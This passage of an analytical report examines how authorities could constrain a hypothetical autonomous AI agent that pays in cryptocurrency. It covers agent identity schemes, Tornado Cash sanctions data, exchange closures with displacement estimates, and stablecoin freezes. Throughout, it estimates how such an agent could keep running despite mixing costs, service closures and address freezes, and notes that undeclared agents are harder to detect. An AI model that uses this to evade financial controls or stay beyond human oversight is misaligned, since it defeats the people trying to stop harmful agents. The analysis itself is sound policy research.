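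The owner might also not exist. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks and other financial companies that fraudsters were using AI to create or alter identity documents, and said reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023. FATF listed deepfakes and synthetic identities among its concerns in July 2026, and in its yearly review it urged supervisors to consider whether exchanges have controls against them.

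Neither warning gives the rate at which false identities pass an exchange's checks. In FATF's main example, criminals used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to gain people's trust, then stole more than $1 million in cryptocurrency from them. This is good evidence that a deepfake can fool a person in a video call, but it doesn't show how often one would pass an exchange's checks. Counts of the forgeries that exchanges catch wouldn't show this either, because they would leave out the forgeries that succeeded.

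The authorities can question a real customer about who set up the agent and where it runs. If they find that the customer is invented, they can still freeze what is left in the account and trace its withdrawals, but the name does not identify anyone they can question.

### "Know your agent"

Current rules barely cover AI agents that make payments. FATF's yearly review discusses AI agents as tools for finding flaws in smart contracts and writing code to exploit them, but makes no recommendation about agents as customers or payers. FinCEN's proposed definitions of "account" and "customer" have no category for agents. Researchers and companies have done most of the work on identifying agents, often under the name "know your agent".

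The usual aim is to establish who authorised an agent, what it may do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Gong wants agents to act within limits set by a person or institution and to leave records that let others reconstruct what happened. This would add to KYC, because an exchange that knows a customer's name may still not know whether the customer approved a particular withdrawal.

Some businesses have responded by keeping agents out. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, about two weeks after its launch in September 2026. Meta said users had to approve every purchase, but Amazon had no way to verify this. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

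Proof, an identity verification company in Boston, is trying to persuade such businesses to accept agents. Its x401 protocol lets a website demand evidence of whom an agent represents before approving a transaction. The evidence links the agent to a person whose identity has been verified with a government document and a biometric signature. If exchanges adopted something similar, they could distinguish a customer's authorised agent from other software using the account and set separate limits for the agent.

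An agent without a sponsor couldn't obtain this evidence honestly. It would need a person to vouch for it, and as with an exchange account, that person could be willing, deceived or invented. The protocol might still make a willing sponsor easier to hold responsible, because someone who had signed for the agent could not easily deny knowing about it.

Other schemes don't require a human. Gong discusses ERC-8004, a standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain where agents can have an identity and build a reputation. Anyone can register an agent without showing a passport. A registry like this could help a buyer choose between agents, but an exchange couldn't use it to meet its KYC duties. Ball's proposal for persistent identifiers would also include agents with no human behind them, but the law would have to change before an exchange could open accounts for them.

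All these schemes work best with agents that declare themselves. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent while browsing, but still detected and blocked it. A single agent running its own software would probably be harder to recognise than Muse, which is a well-publicised product from a large company. If that agent pays from a self-custody wallet, the seller receives a valid signature and the right number of tokens, and must decide whether to ask for anything more.

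## Before-and-after studies of the Tornado Cash sanctions

Identity rules work only when a company applies them, and some blockchain services run without one. In August 2022 the US Treasury tried to stop people using one such service, a mixer called Tornado Cash, by putting its software on the US sanctions list. The software kept running. Its deposits and withdrawals are public, so researchers could measure how far use fell and how much of it returned after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

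### How Tornado Cash works

The first mixers were businesses that took in customers' bitcoin and paid them back with other customers' coins. Customers had to trust the operator not to steal the money or keep records. Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, uses smart contracts instead of an operator. Its main pools are on Ethereum and take fixed amounts of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, Ethereum's own currency.

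*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how a deposit works. To deposit 1 ether, a user first generates a random secret. The user's software computes a code from the secret, called a commitment, and sends it to the pool with the 1 ether. Nobody can work out the secret from the commitment. The contract adds the commitment to a public list, with those of everyone else who has deposited 1 ether.

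To withdraw, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the commitments on the list and haven't already withdrawn that deposit. The proof establishes this without revealing anything else. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to whatever address the user names. Intermediaries called relayers often submit the withdrawal and pay the network fee in return for a small share of the money.

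Anyone can see that a withdrawal came from Tornado Cash, but not which deposit it matches. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether in the pool, an observer who knows nothing else has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the right depositor. If one person made 900 of those deposits, the group hiding each user has only 101 people. Careless habits, such as reusing an address, shrink this group further. *Tutela* (2022), a study of Tornado Cash's privacy, found that such habits had potentially compromised 42,800 of 97,300 deposits, reducing the group's effective size by 37% on average. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) also matched some deposits to withdrawals on three blockchains.

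In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the pool contracts. Since then nobody has been able to block a user or switch the pools off.

### Sanctions, court rulings and prosecutions

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, barring Americans from dealing with it. OFAC said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. That seems much too high, because TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* gives about the same figure for all the money ever deposited. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit, which would put the illicit volume at roughly $2 billion.

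In November 2022 OFAC replaced the listing with a new one that added grounds related to North Korea's weapons programmes. Six users had already sued. A federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' property, but the court held, in a passage that *zkMixer* (2025) quotes, that contracts nobody can change are not the property of a foreign national or entity. This reasoning doesn't protect a mixer that a company runs.

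The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. The following month the Texas court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. An undated advisory on the Senate Banking Committee's website criticizes a pending cryptocurrency bill for not closing this "Tornado Cash loophole".

The criminal cases against the developers rest on other laws. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev within days of the original sanctions. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. US prosecutors charged two other founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but couldn't agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. Storm asked the judge to acquit him. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial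 pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the judge set a retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027 while she considers that request. The press had reported no ruling on his request by late 2026.

Mixers with operators have been easier to sanction and prosecute. OFAC sanctioned Blender.io in May 2022 and Sinbad in November 2023. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a US appeals court has upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating Bitcoin Fog. However, the Treasury told Congress in March 2026 that mixers can have lawful privacy uses, according to Digital Watch's *Crypto mixers gain recognition in US Treasury assessment*.

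### What the New York Fed found

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares weekly averages for the four ether pools before and after the August 2022 listing, over the period from January 2020 to December 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of 72%. New depositing addresses fell by about three-quarters, from 297 a week to 70. TORN, a token that lets its holders vote on the project, lost about 60% of its market value within days of the listing.

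The amount of money in the pools changed much less. Average holdings rose in the three smaller pools and fell in the 100-ether pool, which Brownworth and colleagues take as a sign that Tornado Cash was still viable. But the 100-ether pool fell by more than the other three rose, so total holdings were about 2,000 ether lower on average.

The "before" average also goes back to early 2020, when the pools were almost empty. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, allows a comparison with the months just before the sanctions. The ether pools held about 213,600 ether at the end of June 2022 and 88,000 at the end of September. By the end of 2023 they held 128,200, so they had regained about a third of what they lost.

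### The companies that assemble blocks

The New York Fed team also examined whether the blockchain's operators would refuse Tornado Cash payments. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Specialised companies called builders choose the transactions for most blocks. A randomly selected proposer then picks one of the blocks on offer, usually the one that pays the proposer most.

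A year after the sanctions, builders were still including Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks that contained one had grown. But the Texas court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including them. From then until early December, almost all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the large builders in the study went through one company, Titan Builder, which made about 11% of blocks.

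Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid proposers 15% to 23% less in priority fees, so money doesn't explain why some companies kept accepting them. Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to philosophical reasons, and elsewhere suggest that some companies didn't think the sanctions applied to them.

They call the system's resistance to censorship fragile because it relied so heavily on Titan, but I think it was sturdier than that. If 11% of blocks are open to a payment, the payment waits about nine blocks on average, or a little under two minutes. If only 1% are open, it waits about 20 minutes. Losing Titan would have slowed Tornado Cash, but stopping it would have required nearly every builder, and every proposer able to build its own blocks, to refuse its transactions.

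### Why the published falls differ

Estimates of how far use fell range from 68% to 97%. They count different things over different periods.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chainalysis, in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* | Inflows | First 30 days | 68% |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) | Daily deposits | First eight weeks | About 83% |
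| Bitquery | Number of deposits | Second to fourth quarter of 2022 | 87% |
| Bitquery | Ether deposited | Second to fourth quarter of 2022 | 90% |
| Bitquery | Dollar value deposited | Second to fourth quarter of 2022 | 94% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | First month | More than 90% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly transactions on Ethereum | Average from 2020 to August 2022, against average to the end of 2023 | 72% |
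| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions | Not stated | 97% |

Chainalysis's figure of 68% is low partly because it covers only the first month. Bitquery found that the number of deposits took about two months to fall by 90%. In an earlier post, TRM Labs, a tracing company, reported that volume fell by about 90%, which matches Bitquery's figure for the fall in ether deposited by the end of the year.

The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. The New York Fed's baseline includes the quiet months of 2020, and deposits fell 74% from that level, to 307 a week after the sanctions. Measured from the second quarter of 2022, when there were about 1,730 deposits a week, the fall is 82%.

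The fall of more than 90% that Cristodaro and colleagues report seems to have the opposite problem. They write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. Over the roughly 135 weeks between January 2020 and the sanctions, that would be more than 500,000 deposits, but their table lists only about 202,000 for the whole period to June 2025. The 3,800 must be a peak, or close to one, which makes the fall look larger than it would if measured from the average.

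### After the sanctions ended

Cristodaro and colleagues followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until 19 June 2025, three months after the delisting. They say in their summary that activity partially recovered but the rebound was limited. But in the body of the study, they report that there was no observable resurgence and that the amount held in the pools kept falling.

The summary is more accurate, at least for Ethereum. Bitquery counted 69% more deposits in April 2025 than in March, and more than twice as many wallets making deposits. Deposits rose from about 4,400 in the first quarter to 9,500 in the second, still less than half the level of early summer 2022.

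The claim about falling balances conflicts with the study's own data. Each Ethereum pool's balance is its deposits minus its withdrawals, multiplied by the pool's fixed amount, and these balances total about 148,000 ether in June 2025. Bitquery's figures are 146,000 at the end of March and 154,000 at the end of June. The pools lost more than half their ether in the weeks after the sanctions, but had been refilling since.

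By 2026 Tornado Cash was busier than ever on some measures:

| Quarter | Deposits | Ether deposited | Dollar value | Ether held at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, second | 22,498 | 609,614 | $1,421 million | 213,623 |
| 2022, fourth | 3,004 | 63,200 | $85 million | 100,862 |
| 2025, first | 4,398 | 61,573 | $162 million | 146,048 |
| 2025, fourth | 17,488 | 323,238 | $1,115 million | 316,375 |
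| 2026, second | 13,260 | 174,869 | $350 million | 232,024 |
| 2026, 1 July to 12 August | 15,391 | 145,099 | $269 million | 273,302 |

July 2026 was the busiest month on record, with 11,419 deposits, but almost two-thirds of them were for 0.1 ether and together made up less than 1% of the money deposited that month. Bitquery also found about a third fewer depositors than at the peak before the sanctions, and the 100 largest supplied 42% of the ether, up from 24%. The pools hold more money than in 2022, but it belongs to fewer people, so each user is hidden among fewer people than the number of deposits suggests.

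Some of the largest depositors are thieves. On 23 July 2026, someone who had stolen from the trading platform Drift deposited $44 million in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*. At Bitquery's average price for the quarter, that was about a fifth of July's total.

Mixing as a whole has also recovered. TRM Labs estimates that mixers on all blockchains took in more than $3 billion a quarter through 2021, about $1 billion for much of 2023 and 2024, and nearly $2.7 billion in 2025. Tornado Cash received more than $700 million in roughly the first half of 2026, a little over 20% of the total. That made it the second-largest mixer, after Wasabi, which mixes bitcoin.

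### Sanctions, websites, arrests and prices

Around the time of the sanctions, Tornado Cash's website went offline, Pertsev was arrested, some exchanges and other companies began blocking the mixer, and cryptocurrency prices were well below their 2021 peak. The studies mostly attribute the whole fall in Tornado Cash's use to the sanctions, but none of them had a similar mixer unaffected by these events for comparison.

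The effect of prices is the easiest to separate. The average price of the ether deposited fell by about 43% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, which is why deposits fell by 94% in dollars but 90% in ether. Low prices can also reduce interest in cryptocurrency, and counting in ether doesn't correct for that.

Comparing Tornado Cash with other mixers helps separate the effect of the sanctions from that of low prices. TRM Labs estimates that Tornado Cash's share of all mixing fell from about 59% in the second quarter of 2022 to 16% by the end of the year. For every $100 that went to other mixers, the amount that went to Tornado Cash fell from about $144 to about $19, or by 87%. Low prices couldn't explain this fall if they hurt all mixers equally. The comparison is imperfect because some of the other mixers may have gained Tornado Cash's customers, while others may have lost customers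 who feared that their mixer would be sanctioned next.

Tornado Cash was also unusually busy in the months before the sanctions. Wu and Bear write that thieves who stole about $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 sent hundreds of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash, and the second quarter was the service's biggest ever. Some of that activity would have ended without the sanctions. A few large thefts affect the number of deposits less than the total value deposited, and the number still fell by 87%.

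The effects of the sanctions are harder to separate from those of the website and Pertsev's arrest. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* reports that 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ether on 8 August, the day of the announcement. The arrest came later, so it can't have caused these withdrawals. Three of the largest relayers sent their last transactions within days, and seven of the ten largest never returned. Ethermine, then Ethereum's largest mining pool, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions.

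The sanctions caused the loss of the website, so that loss is better treated as part of their effect than as a rival explanation. It made Tornado Cash harder to use for everyone, including people outside the United States who had little reason to fear US law. Cristodaro and colleagues found similar falls on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to US companies, and suggest this was because wallets use the same compliance software on all three blockchains. Nobody has measured how much of the fall came from inconvenience rather than fear.

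The delisting provides a second test, because it changed the legal position while much else stayed the same. In April 2025 the number of depositing wallets more than doubled, although Storm was still awaiting trial and ether was cheaper on average that quarter than in the previous one. The Fifth Circuit's ruling four months earlier had produced no comparable rise, so users or the companies that serve them seem to have waited for the Treasury to act. The recovery continued after Storm's conviction in August 2025, with deposits rising from 11,805 in the third quarter to 17,488 in the fourth.

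I think the sanctions, including the closures they prompted, caused most of the decline in 2022. The arrest and lower prices probably added to it.

### Who left and who stayed

The sanctions seem to have deterred ordinary users more than criminals. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from an exchange fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards, while the share whose money came from an address with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%. An unknown owner isn't necessarily a criminal, but a much smaller share of depositors had recently passed an exchange's identity check.

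They also cite a 2025 study which found that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents between the sanctions and mid-2025. But *zkMixer* reports that the illicit money sent through mixers halved, from $1.01 billion in 2022 to $504 million in 2023.

An agent without a sponsor would probably respond more like the users who stayed. It has no passport or job to lose, and software can call a smart contract without a website. Fear of prosecution would matter mainly if a person were involved, such as a developer who set up the agent or a relayer who handled its withdrawals.

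### What mixing does for a payer

Mixing hides which deposit a payer's money came from, but it leaves a public record that the money came from a mixer. Some exchanges blocked transactions involving Tornado Cash addresses after the sanctions began. The sanctions have since ended, but TRM Labs says it still flags funds withdrawn from Tornado Cash as risky. An exchange can still refuse such money, or ask the customer to explain it, because its duty to look for money laundering doesn't depend on the sanctions list. *zkMixer* describes mixed funds as in some sense "tainted", which limits what their owner can do with them.

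Newer mixers try to solve this problem. Since 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against lists of addresses linked to crime, and its users can later prove to an exchange, without revealing their money's history, that it passed the check. Privacy Pools, which launched in March 2025, runs a similar check at withdrawal. Both depend on outside companies to keep the lists accurate. Wu and Bear report that Railgun's share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network grew from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025, although Tornado Cash still handles more money. This suggests that many people who want privacy also want money that exchanges will accept.

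Software can also pick out suspicious transactions without undoing the mixing. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, trained a detector on public records of 27 thefts whose proceeds went through Tornado Cash or Railgun. In tests on thefts not used in training, about 96% of the transactions it flagged were laundering. Laundering made up almost a third of their data, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms where laundering is rarer. The detector also found four incidents involving more than $15 million in Ethereum data from January 2026. An exchange could hold a deposit because a detector like this flagged it, but the detector doesn't identify the person behind the deposit.

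Money that has passed through a mixer is still easy to spend where nobody checks its source. In June 2026 an attacker used 664 ether from Tornado Cash to buy a majority of the votes in TOP, a small Ethereum project, then created new tokens and sold them for about $1.6 million. TRM Labs traced the whole sequence, but the attacker dealt directly with smart contracts, so no company could refuse a payment.

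An agent can't use a mixer to open a bank account, pass an identity check or turn ether into dollars, though Marino and Juels count mixers among the weaknesses of control at the ramps. The hypothetical $720-a-month agent would gain little from mixing if it earned its income honestly and its sellers took cryptocurrency. If it had to convert everything, mixing could increase the income it needed. For example, if mixing raised the share of its money that exchanges froze from 20% to 50%, it would need $1,516 a month instead of $947.

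## What happened when exchanges were closed and stablecoins frozen

Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash, but police can close an exchange if they can reach its servers, staff and customers' money. Each closure tests whether removing a hub cuts off its users, as Denton's argument implies, or only sends them to another exchange.

Displacement helps to tell these outcomes apart. Here it means the successor's volume as a share of the closed service's old volume. If an exchange handled $100 million a month and its successor handles $60 million, displacement is 60%. The measure does not count customers who went to other rivals, and it can exceed 100% if the successor attracts new business.

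### BTC-e and the 2022 sanctions on Garantex

US authorities seized BTC-e, the exchange that Locky's operators favoured, in July 2017. A successor called WEX opened in September. It credited BTC-e's customers with part of their old balances and gave them tokens for the rest, but collapsed the following year. We don't have comparable volumes for the two exchanges, so we can't calculate how much activity moved from BTC-e to WEX.

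On 5 April 2022 OFAC sanctioned Garantex, an exchange that mostly served Russians, but it stayed open. Chainalysis estimated, according to Blockworks, that Garantex received an average of $620.8 million a month in the four months up to the sanctions and $1.3 billion a month from then until October. According to Chainalysis, Russian customers had almost no reason to leave because Russia didn't enforce US sanctions. The sanctions probably didn't cause the increase. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and many foreign financial companies had left Russia, which gave Russians new reasons to use a local exchange.

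### Hydra

On the day of the Garantex sanctions, US and German authorities announced that they had shut down Hydra, a Russian-language drug market that also laundered money. Hydra handled an estimated 80% of cryptocurrency transactions on darknet markets in 2021, according to the IRS's *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown* (2022). The authorities seized its servers, along with wallets containing $25 million.

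In *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users*, Chainalysis estimates that the combined revenue of all darknet markets fell 89%, from $4.2 million a day just before Hydra's closure to $447,000 just after. Hydra had been taking 93.3% of the total, or about $3.9 million a day, which left about $280,000 for its rivals. Their revenue therefore rose by only about $170,000 a day, which means that about 4% of Hydra's revenue moved to them.

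The rival market OMG!OMG! gained the most at first. It had existed since 2020 but did almost no business until Hydra closed. Flashpoint cites TRM Labs' estimate that OMG!OMG! had made $12.15 million in sales by the end of April. If all those sales came after the closure, they averaged $486,000 a day, or 12% of Hydra's former daily revenue. That is more than Chainalysis's figure for all the markets together, so TRM Labs and Chainalysis must have measured differently, but both figures are well below Hydra's revenue.

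The markets recovered later in the year. Chainalysis puts their revenue at $1.5 billion for 2022, down from $3.1 billion for 2021. Even if they had earned at the 2021 rate until Hydra closed, they would have averaged about $2.6 million a day for the rest of 2022, almost six times the figure just after the closure. Some sellers had set up their own shops. By 2025 Russian darknet markets were handling about $7 million a day in bitcoin, based on a Global Ledger estimate in Cryptonewz's *How Russian Darknet Markets Funneled $2B in Bitcoin Using Top-Tier Exchanges* (2025). Closing Hydra seems to have suppressed the trade for months but not permanently.

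### From Garantex to Grinex

Garantex stayed open for almost three years after the sanctions. On 6 March 2025 the United States, Germany and Finland seized its web domains, and Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, blocked about $28 million in Garantex's wallets.

Garantex seems to have prepared for this. TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand* reports that a company called Grinex was registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024. From January, Garantex moved money into A7A5, a new token tied to the Russian ruble. Within days of the closure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were promoting Grinex, whose website looked almost identical to Garantex's. Syrotin (2025), in *Same Garantex, Different Sauce. “New” Russian Exchange Grinex Launched*, reports that customers visited Garantex's office to have their balances moved, and that some recovered money Garantex had been unable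 to pay out.

Displacement is easiest to calculate for this closure because the tracing company Global Ledger estimated volumes for both Garantex and Grinex. Syrotin puts Garantex's 2024 volume at $14.52 billion, or $1.21 billion a month. *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension* (Sypalo, 2026) puts Grinex's volume at $11.02 billion in USDT and $5.51 billion in A7A5. Grinex's last full day, 15 April 2026, came about 13.3 months after Garantex closed.

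| What is counted | Garantex, monthly | Grinex, monthly | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USDT only at Grinex | $1,210 million | $828 million | 68% |
| USDT and A7A5 at Grinex | $1,210 million | $1,243 million | 103% |

The lower figure is more informative because Sypalo attributes most of A7A5's trading activity to wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. The displacement estimate also depends on the baseline used for Garantex's volume. Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025) cites a US Justice Department figure of at least $96 billion since 2019, or roughly $1.3 billion a month, which would lower displacement to about 64%. However, two more Russian exchanges, ABCEX and Rapira, also gained volume in March 2025, so more of Garantex's business survived than Grinex's share suggests.

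The move to Grinex took time. By 20 March, Grinex had received $41.7 million in USDT, about $3 million a day since Garantex closed. If half of Garantex's volume was incoming, it had been receiving about $20 million a day, so only about 15% of that inflow moved to Grinex in the first two weeks.

OFAC sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025. Sypalo estimates that Grinex's monthly volume then fell by only 12.8%, but the share that passed directly to or from other centralised exchanges fell from 49% to 14.5%. The monthly dollar value of this traffic fell by about three-quarters. The sanctions therefore worked fairly well where exchanges applied them, but Grinex replaced most of the lost volume elsewhere.

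Grinex suspended operations on 16 April 2026 after a theft by hackers, which it blamed on foreign intelligence services. The Hacker News (2026) puts the loss at $13.74 million, less than half of what Tether had frozen at Garantex.

### Huione

Huione Guarantee was a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram where scammers could buy stolen data and hire money launderers. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian company that also ran a payment business. On 1 May 2025 FinCEN named the group a major money-laundering concern and proposed cutting it off from US banks. On 13 May Telegram removed thousands of the marketplace's channels and usernames, and Huione Guarantee closed.

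Huione had bought 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, the previous December, and directed its merchants there. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports the tracing company Elliptic's finding that payments to Huione Guarantee fell almost to zero while payments to Tudou rose to match Huione's old volume. Elliptic published this on 23 June, so displacement had reached about 100% within six weeks. Some of Tudou's income came from business it already had, so the share that moved from Huione would be smaller.

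Huione's payment business gained from the ban, at least for a while. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* estimates that the business's volume rose by 50% and then settled at about 10% above the old level. The rise probably came from Tudou's merchants using the business to receive and store money.

The scam marketplace Tudou Guarantee closed its own Telegram operation in January 2026, after handling about $12 billion since 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. By then, another marketplace, Xinbi, had recovered from Telegram's ban and grown. Tom Robinson of Elliptic told The Hacker News in *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) that Telegram was no longer acting against these markets.

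| Action | Successor | Time until it opened | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BTC-e seizure, 2017 | WEX | About two months | Unknown |
| Garantex sanctions, 2022 | None needed | Garantex stayed open | Does not apply, its inflows doubled |
| Hydra seizure, 2022 | OMG!OMG! | Already open | 4% to 12% in the first weeks, more later |
| Garantex closure, 2025 | Grinex | Days | About 15% in two weeks, 68% over 13 months |
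| Huione Guarantee closure, 2025 | Tudou | Already open | About 100% within six weeks |

Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Garantex and Huione each had a successor linked to the old business before they closed, and told customers where to go. Chainalysis found signs that Hydra and OMG!OMG! shared some operators, but customers' balances were not transferred in a comparable way. Hydra was also harder to replace because drug buyers had to find sellers they trusted, while an exchange customer mainly needs someone who will pay out.

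### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin's issuer can stop payments without closing any service. A smart contract records how many tokens each address holds. Tether's contract for USDT and Circle's for USDC also contain a blacklist that only the issuer can change, and the contract rejects any payment from an address on it. The owner still has the private key and can see the balance but can't spend it.

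*CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) notes that a blocked address can still receive USDT. Customers could therefore keep paying an agent after a freeze, but the agent could not use the money. It could still use other currencies at the same address.

Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to a victim or a government. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, describes this as a separate step that usually needs a court order. Tether doesn't usually need one to freeze tokens. It acts on verified requests from law enforcement, and since December 2023 it has blocked every address on OFAC's sanctions list without waiting for a request. It also freezes some addresses on the advice of tracing companies. The owner gets no warning and can't appeal before the freeze.

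US law is starting to require this practice. FinCEN has proposed that US issuers must have the technical ability to freeze tokens, and the GENIUS Act requires foreign issuers such as Tether to show that they can obey US orders to freeze them. According to BlockSec, issuers have until mid-2028 to comply fully. Tether already goes further than obeying orders, since it sometimes freezes tokens on a tracing company's advice alone.

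### How much the issuers have frozen

In 2021, *CeFi vs. DeFi* found 449 blocked addresses for USDT on Ethereum and eight for USDC. The numbers have grown quickly since then, mostly at Tether. The figures below come from BlockSec, AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether, and 채's *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (2026).

| Source | Issuer and period | Addresses | Value frozen |
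| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMLBot | Circle, 2023 to 2025 | 372 | $109 million |
| AMLBot | Tether, 2023 to 2025 | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| BlockSec | Tether, 2025 | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
| EMM Legal | Tether, 12 months to about mid-2026 | 4,858 | $2.24 billion |
| Tether | Tether, total to April 2026 | Not given | More than $4.4 billion |
| 채 | Tether, total to November 2026 | Not given | More than $7 billion |

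According to ForkLog, Elliptic estimates that all stablecoin issuers together had blocked about $2.5 billion by the end of 2025. That is well below AMLBot's figure for Tether alone.

Circle froze far less than Tether, and the relative size of their tokens explains only part of the gap. Ethereum holds about twice as much USDT as USDC, but AMLBot's figures imply that Tether froze about $1.5 billion outside the Tron blockchain in those three years, roughly 14 times Circle's total. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle's terms let it freeze tokens at what it calls "Blocked Addresses", so the companies seem to differ more in how often they freeze tokens than in whether they can. The difference matters for agents because they mostly pay in USDC.

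In BlockSec's data for 2025, 275 of the 4,163 frozen addresses held more than $1 million each, and together they accounted for 75% of the frozen money. Only 129 addresses held between $100 and $1,000, the range in which the hypothetical $720-a-month agent would keep its money. Tether can freeze a balance that small, but investigators probably spend little time looking for such balances unless somebody complains.

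### How quickly a freeze takes effect

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later, together 28% of the stolen money. These timings are from TRM Labs, as cited in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Circle froze more than seven times as much that day as AMLBot counted it freezing in the previous three years.

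Tether had soon frozen a total of $1.57 billion in response to the theft, according to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026). Binance said that issuers and networks had frozen a total of about $3 billion. The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze. But Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a security council that can change the network in an emergency, and it did freeze about $19 million in ether.

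This is close to the best case for a freeze, because Binance knew at once what it had lost and the sum was large enough for everyone to respond immediately. In ordinary cases the money has often already gone. Of the addresses that Tether blocked in 2025, 34% were already empty and another 7% held less than $100. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition on Ethereum and finds that at least 7.3% of sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7% of sanctioned USDC addresses were empty when the freeze took effect.

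An address may be empty even if its owner didn't know a freeze was coming. Criminals tend to move money quickly, as Locky's operators did, and investigators may take weeks to identify an address. The issuer's procedure can also cause delay. On Tron, two people at Tether must approve a freeze in separate steps, and BlockSec reports gaps of up to 44 minutes between the two approvals. Owners moved more than $78 million during such gaps.

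In November 2026 Tether set up a task force with Tron and Chainalysis to freeze criminal money before the authorities ask. The task force had no verified results when its launch was reported.

### Closing a service or freezing an address

Closing a service cuts off all its customers, even if the police don't know their wallet addresses. This would help against unidentified agents, but it also locks out lawful customers. It works only where a government can reach the company's servers, staff or suppliers, and the Garantex and Huione cases suggest that determined customers can soon find another service. The hypothetical agent would need $336 in savings to pay for two weeks of computing while it looked for a new service.

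Unlike closing an exchange, freezing stablecoins can block payments from self-custody wallets, so it could stop an agent from paying sellers of computing directly. However, someone has to find the agent's address, perhaps through a test purchase, and persuade the issuer to act. It is harder to establish that the address belongs to a harmful agent, and the agent may have other wallets.

Daodu warns that issuers can also block innocent people who received stolen tokens in a private trade. Tether unblocked only 150 (3.6%) of the addresses it blocked in 2025 before the year ended, and half of those 150 stayed blocked for more than 18 days. An agent that lost access to its only wallet for 18 days would need about $430 from another source to keep running. If Tether blocked a smart contract that pools many people's tokens, it would freeze everyone's USDT in the pool.

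Freezes can also move activity from one currency to another. When Tether froze Garantex's USDT, the exchange still had other coins, and Global Ledger traced more than $15 million of them as they moved. Cryptonewz reports that Russian darknet markets abandoned USDT for bitcoin after Tether's action. Lawfare notes that Huione had launched its own dollar token, which it claimed nobody could freeze. A7A5 does have an issuer, the Kyrgyz company Old Vector, but that company has close links to the people the United States was trying to stop.

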